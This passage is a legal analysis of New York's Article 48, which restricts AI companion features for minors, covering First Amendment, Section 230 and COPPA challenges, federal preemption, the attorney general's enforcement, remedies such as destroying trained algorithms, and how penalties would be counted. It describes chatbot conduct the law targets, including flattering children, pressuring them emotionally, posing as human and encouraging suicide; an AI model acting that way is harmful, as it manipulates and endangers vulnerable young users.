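| Items | Main objection | Best reply | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (l) sexual content | The definition has no exception for works of serious value | *Paxton* | Low |
| (g) deception about being a machine; (a) where it claims to be a real person | Restricts content | Misleads children about a product | Low |
| (i) self-harm and drugs; (j) secrecy and isolation | Restricts content; "facilitate" is broad | Compelling interest in children's lives | Low to moderate |
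| (f) memory | Restricts useful speech; "personal" is vague | Regulates data | Moderate |
| (b) relationships; (e) emotional questions; (k) engagement; (a) where it covers fiction | Covers honest and fictional replies; (k) is hard to understand | Targets manipulation of children | Moderate to high |
| (c) opinions; (d) flattery | Restricts content, with undefined terms and little evidence from minors | Limits sycophancy and emotional pressure | High |

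Item (h) isn't in the table because it probably forbids nothing until the attorney general adopts a rule. A court would then judge the feature she names in the rule.

The Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) suggests that item (i) may not be completely safe. A man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide as too broad but upheld the ban on assisting it. Article 48 similarly covers both promoting and facilitating suicide. Few judges would want to protect a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide, though, and New York has a stronger case than Minnesota did because it is protecting minors from a commercial product.

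Item (c) also bans emotional appeals, and that ban is easier to defend than the one on opinions. A judge could strike only the words "personal opinions or" and keep the ban on a chatbot telling a child that it will be lonely without her. Section 2 of the New York State Senate's final print allows this, since it limits a ruling of invalidity to the "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section, or part" in dispute. New York courts would still ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest to stand. It almost certainly would have, because the twelve items work independently.

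If a court struck down the age check alone, it would weaken the law more, because the prohibition would then protect only users whom the company actually knows to be minors. A company could offer all twelve features to everyone whose age it had avoided learning. The law would still be valid, but it would work much like the knowledge-based approach that the Business Council preferred.

### Section 230 and the federal privacy law for children

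Even if Article 48 satisfies the First Amendment, federal law could override it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people usually can't sue a platform over a user's post. It also overrides inconsistent state laws.

Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helps create the content. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so the law is probably a weak defense for OpenAI. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates new content would fall outside Section 230, but the Court decided the case without settling the law's scope. A company would also have trouble arguing in one court that a chatbot's replies are the company's own speech and in another that somebody else provided them.

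Section 230 could matter more on a service where users write the characters. If a user instructs a character to act as a jealous boyfriend, the operator can argue that the persona came from someone else. New York would reply that the operator's model still wrote the messages.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13. It overrides state liability that is "inconsistent" with its treatment of the same activities. In *Jones v. Google*, the Ninth Circuit held that state laws imposing the same duties aren't inconsistent, but that doesn't settle whether stricter state duties are.

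A company could argue that item (f) is inconsistent with the federal act because it forbids using a child's information even with her parent's consent. The state could answer that the company can obey both laws by getting consent and then not using the old information. The state's argument seems better. The federal act also has little to do with most of the other items, which concern what a chatbot writes, and it doesn't cover 13- to 17-year-olds, who make up a large share of the minors Article 48 protects.

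### The president's order and Congress

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, ABC News reports. In December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, opposing many state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and he threatened some states' broadband funding.

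The order doesn't cancel any state law. A president can't override a valid state statute without authority from Congress or the Constitution, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that Article 48 conflicts with existing federal law or is otherwise unlawful. It could argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce, but Article 48 applies only when the user is physically in New York, and the Supreme Court took a narrow view of such claims in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

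The order directed officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful ones on child safety. Because that exception is in the part of the order about legislation, it doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. A suit against Article 48 would be politically awkward, however, because the administration would be attacking the kind of law it had wanted its own proposal to leave alone.

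The order also targets state laws that make AI systems alter "truthful outputs". Most of Article 48 doesn't fit that description, since a chatbot's claim that it missed a child isn't true. The memory rule is more vulnerable because it can suppress an accurate health warning.

Congress could displace Article 48 outright, but it has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a moratorium on enforcing such laws. Three major proposals on the most advanced AI systems were pending in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published by Transformer.

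A federal law on chatbots and children would matter more to New York. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors nationwide. If Congress passed such a law, its effect on Article 48 would depend on whether it set a minimum that let New York keep its stricter rules or a single national standard that overrode them.

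## Enforcement from January 2027

### The starting date

Under the last section of the bill, Article 48 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date ABC News, LaCasse and Yanes all report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that the governor's office was vaguer, promising the restrictions "in the coming months". Bot Mutiny also mentions an unnamed news report that gave the date as June 1, 2027. That date could reflect a delay that Hochul and the sponsors agreed on, or it could be a mistake, perhaps by a reporter who confused the effective date with June 1, 2026, when the sponsors published print B.

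The Senate's page for the bill lists it as chapter 368 of the laws of 2026 and cites approval memorandum No. 6, according to Bot Mutiny. A governor files such a memorandum when signing a bill, often to record agreed chapter amendments. Hochul made such a deal in December 2025, when she agreed to revisions to a bill restricting developers of the most advanced AI and signed it the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The reports on the signing of Article 48 mention no such deal, and none describes the memorandum's contents.

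The memorandum can't change the statute, whatever it contains. Only the legislature can, and its next regular session opens on January 6, 2027. Article 48 will therefore take effect on January 1 unless legislators delay it in a special session in December. If they have agreed to a delay, they could pass it after the regular session opens and backdate it, and the attorney general would be unlikely to sue over the weeks in between. But a company that keeps its old chatbot running because of one unconfirmed report is taking a large risk.

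### What the attorney general has to show

Under section 1802 of the New York State Senate's print B, only the attorney general can bring a case. She can sue a company in any state, either on a complaint or on her own initiative. She can also sue a company that is "about to" break the law, for example one that has announced a romantic character for teenagers.

The attorney general has to show that the company provided a forbidden feature to someone in New York who was a known minor or whose age it hadn't properly checked. She has to show harm only if she asks for damages. The section gives companies no time to fix a problem before she sues.

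The attorney general's investigators can test a chatbot without recruiting a child, because the law also protects adults whose age the company hasn't checked. A 50-year-old investigator can open an account, skip the age check and ask the chatbot whether it will miss her. If it replies "Of course I will", that is evidence of a violation. One such reply may not prove a "design feature", but she can easily repeat the test a hundred times.

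Test chats won't show how the company trained its model or what it found in its own tests. Section 1802 includes no power to demand documents, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, an older statute on repeated illegal conduct in business.

### The remedies

Suppose a companion app gave forbidden features to 2,000 New York minors. Each paid $10 a month for six months, and the app made a profit of $30,000 on them. The attorney general could ask a judge for any of these:

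| Remedy | What it could mean for the app |
|---|---|
| Injunction | Stop providing the features to minors and unchecked users |
| Restitution | Refund the $120,000 in subscriptions |
| Disgorgement | Give up the $30,000 profit |
| Destruction | Delete unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |
| Damages | Pay for harm the violation caused, such as a child's treatment |
| Civil penalty | Pay up to $25,000 per violation |

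A judge would probably not order both restitution and disgorgement in full, because a company that has refunded every subscription has no profit left to give up. The judge can also grant "other and further relief", including temporary orders while the case continues. The bill doesn't mention shutting down a chatbot, though ABC News lists that among the possible penalties. An injunction could still force a shutdown in New York if the company can't remove the restricted features.

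Penalties under Article 47 go to a suicide prevention fund. Article 48 doesn't specify who receives the money, and it doesn't require the attorney general to pass damages on to the injured child, though compensating the child would be the obvious reason to seek damages.

### Destroying an algorithm

The bill treats destruction as a form of disgorgement, on the theory that a company shouldn't keep what it gained by breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had already obtained orders of this kind:

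- In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.
- In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without proper parental consent. It also paid $1.5 million.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

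None of these companies had to destroy anything like the model behind ChatGPT. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each example, so the effects of one child's conversations are mixed with those of all the other training data. A company can delete the conversations but can't find and delete the part of the model that came from them. Researchers have developed methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is hard to prove that these methods have removed every trace.

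The company might not have to retrain from the beginning, though. Suppose it trains model A on public text, trains A further on users' conversations to make model B, and then uses B's replies to help train model C. If some of those conversations were unlawfully obtained, B is an algorithm trained on them, but A is not. The company could destroy B and repeat the later training from its saved copy of A, leaving out the unlawfully obtained conversations. It is arguable whether the company must also destroy C, since C learned from B's replies and not from the conversations themselves.

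The bill sets no minimum amount of unlawfully obtained data. Under a literal reading, a court could order the destruction of a model used worldwide because of one unlawfully obtained conversation among a billion. But a judge doesn't have to grant everything the attorney general requests, and would probably refuse to order a model destroyed over so little data.

It is also unclear which data is "unlawfully obtained", because Article 48 mostly regulates what a chatbot writes. The clearest case is a company training on a girl's answer after its chatbot asks her, unprompted, whether she is lonely. A homework question that she volunteers in the same session is harder to classify. Item (f) restricts the use of sensitive information about a minor's health but not its retention, although LaCasse reports that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" it. A company can avoid most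 of this risk by leaving conversations with minors, and with users whose age it has not checked, out of its training data.

The remedy would be awkward to apply to a business that licenses its model. If the sportswear brand behind Coach broke the law, a judge could make it delete its own data and anything it had trained. But the underlying model belongs to OpenAI, which probably wouldn't be a defendant. Beyond that, the judge could readily do no more than make the brand ask OpenAI to delete what it had received, as Rite Aid had to ask its vendors.

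### How many violations?

The bill sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 "per violation" but doesn't define a violation, so a company's total penalty could be trivial or ruinous. The company imagined earlier sends 20 replies a day to each of 50,000 minors in New York. The table shows its maximum total penalty for flattering replies over 30 days at two failure rates, assuming that each child's 20 daily replies make up one conversation, that failures occur at random, and that stray flattering replies count toward a violation.

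| What counts as one violation | 5% of replies flatter | One reply in 10,000 flatters |
|---|---|---|
| The feature | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each day the feature is available | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Each child flattered | $1.25 billion | $73 million |
| Each conversation with flattery in it | $24 billion | $75 million |
| Each flattering reply | $37.5 billion | $75 million |

Whether a judge counts children, conversations or replies has little effect on the maximum penalty when flattery is rare, because few children receive more than one flattering reply. But if flattery is common, the maximum is 30 times as high when the judge counts replies rather than children.

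The wording of the prohibition best supports counting one violation per user. Section 1801 makes it unlawful to provide "unsafe AI companion features to a covered user", in the singular, and the definition of those features begins with "one or more". Giving one child both flattery and false affection would therefore be a single violation. The attorney general could argue that each interaction should count separately, because a feature is unsafe if the prohibited conduct occurs "at any point during" an interaction. Counting by the day is the least likely reading, because the legislature set a daily penalty of up to $15,000 in Article 47 and used different words here.

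A count of users would also include adults. If the company sent 20 replies a day to each of 450,000 adults whose ages it had not checked, and flattered them as often as it flattered the children, they would add another $11.25 billion to the maximum.

Judges are unlikely to impose such sums. The bill sets only a maximum, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably rule out the largest figures. At $100 per child, the penalty for the 50,000 minors would be $5 million. But the bill doesn't list factors for judges to consider, such as a company's size or good faith, so a defendant can't easily predict the penalty. This gives the attorney general a strong position in settlement talks, particularly with small companies. A startup with 500 users under 18 would face a maximum of $12.5 million if each user counted once, which could be more than the business is worth.

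### Complaints, waivers and affiliates

The attorney general must run a website where the public can report suspected violations. The bill doesn't require her to publish the complaints, investigate them or reply, though Common Sense Media's fact sheet describes the website as a way to "track incidents of harm".

Complaints will probably not reflect how common each kind of violation is. Common Sense Media's March survey found that most children who see something inappropriate from a chatbot don't tell a trusted adult. They are even less likely to report flattery, which they may enjoy. Parents may report many cases of sexual content and suicide advice but very few involving chatbot memory, so the office would have to look for those violations itself.

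The law voids any clause that waives or obstructs enforcement, or that shifts a company's liability onto people in exchange for using its product. For example, an app's terms of service couldn't make parents pay the company's penalties if their son lied about his age. The sportswear brand could probably still sign a contract requiring its vendor to reimburse it for violations, because the vendor isn't making that promise in exchange for using the brand's chatbot.

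The bill also covers companies that structure themselves to avoid paying. Suppose a wealthy parent company puts its chatbot in a subsidiary with $100,000 in the bank, and a judge orders the subsidiary to pay $10 million. The judge must make the affiliated companies jointly liable, so that the state can collect the full amount from any of them, if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability and that arrangement obstructs recovery of the money. A subsidiary that the parent set up years earlier for tax reasons probably wouldn't meet the first condition. Joint liability also doesn't help if the affiliated companies don't have enough money between them, which is a real concern in an industry where Character.AI has already gone bankrupt.

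### Rules still to come

Section 1803 allows, but does not require, the attorney general to make any rules necessary to carry out and enforce the article, and the bill let her start as soon as Hochul signed it. The SAFE for Kids Act, by contrast, "tasked" her office with writing age-checking regulations, according to *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026). Those regulations are the only finished rules that bear on Article 48. No proposal under Article 48 itself had been reported by early December.

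An ordinary rule can't be final by January 1. New York agencies generally have to publish a proposal and take comments for 60 days, so a rule proposed in early December could not become final before February. The attorney general could adopt an emergency rule, which lasts up to 90 days, if she found it necessary for public health, safety or welfare.

The attorney general's office has been slow with similar work. Hochul signed the SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024. The office proposed rules in September 2025, according to WAMC's *TikTok, Instagram may request selfie to verify age under proposed NY rules* (2025), and finished them in July 2026. At the same pace, it would propose rules under Article 48 in January 2028 and finish them in November 2028. They could come sooner because the age-checking rules already exist, but defining flattery by a chatbot may be harder than setting error rates for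 face scans.

The attorney general could follow the example of the age-checking rules, which limit errors without dictating a technology. She could publish a set of test conversations and announce that she won't sue over flattery if a chatbot flatters users in fewer than, say, 1% of them. Companies would then know what to aim for, though she could hardly set an acceptable rate for chatbots encouraging suicide.

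Letitia James will make these decisions. She won a third term in November, defeating the Republican Saritha Komatireddy, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026). Her new term begins on January 1, the day the law takes effect. Her office helped write the bill, and Common Sense Media's fact sheet lists a newspaper article she published with Jim Steyer in support of restricting chatbots. At the signing, she promised to enforce the law while supporting responsible innovation, according to *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots*.

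### How soon James might sue

The two earlier laws provide little evidence about enforcement. Hochul and James warned AI companies when Article 47 took effect, but none of the news reports on the signing of Article 48 mentions a suit under Article 47. There may have been one, but reporters would probably have mentioned it. The SAFE for Kids Act provides even less evidence, because James can't enforce it until January 25.

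James has been more active under general consumer protection law. New York joined the litigation against Meta, sued TikTok, and helps lead the states' investigation of OpenAI. These cases move slowly. States sued Meta 23 months after announcing their investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and New York sued TikTok 31 months after states announced their investigation of that company in March 2022. At that pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would lead to a suit between December 2028 and August 2029.

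Some cases under Article 48 should go faster than the states' suits against Meta and TikTok, which needed internal documents to show what the companies knew. Screenshots might be enough against an app that offers a virtual girlfriend and never checks anyone's age. The first defendant is therefore more likely to be a small companion app than OpenAI, and a suit in 2027 is quite possible. In a suit against OpenAI, James would have to argue over what counts as a design feature, and the company can show years of safety tests. She may prefer to seek changes to ChatGPT through her existing investigation.

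Her office also has to start enforcing two new laws within 24 days while defending the SAFE for Kids Act against NetChoice. Judging by Article 47, its most likely first step is another public warning, followed by requests for information that may never become public.

### One enforcer or many

The sponsors removed the right to sue from the bill in May 2026, so if James doesn't act on a violation, nobody else can. The best argument for leaving enforcement to one office is that the text is vague. If every family could sue, hundreds of judges might have to decide whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is lawful, and they would disagree. A single office can start with the worst products, interpret the text consistently and ignore isolated compliments. It also has no reason to bring a weak case just to get a settlement, as the Business Council feared private lawyers would.

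The punitive damages in the original bill were probably the greatest source of that fear. A child who received one flattering reply would have had almost no actual damages to claim, but a lawyer representing 50,000 such children could have asked a jury to punish the company.

One argument for private suits is that Megan Garcia and the Raines both sued before any state took a chatbot company to court. Families' lawsuits have also revealed much of what the public knows about how chatbots talked to distressed teenagers. An attorney general has many other duties and limited staff, and must stand for election. A successor who cared less about chatbots could stop enforcing Article 48 even while it remained law.

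Families would also have different aims from the state. James can seek damages for a child's death, but the parents can't require her to, and they have no say if she settles the case in exchange for a promise of better filters.

Article 48 may still help parents who sue for negligence. New York courts often treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself when the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. Parents could argue that a chatbot's encouragement of suicide broke item (i). If a court accepted this, they would not have to prove that the company was careless, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies caused the death. The company would answer that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general, and a court might agree.

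The legislature could have allowed private suits over some violations and not others. Leaving flattery, opinions and memory to the attorney general makes sense while nobody knows exactly what those bans cover. It makes less sense for encouraging suicide or sending a child sexual content, where the harm can be severe and the rule is much easier to understand. A right to sue for actual damages under items (i) and (l) would let a family like the Raines rely on the statute without letting anyone sue over flattery.
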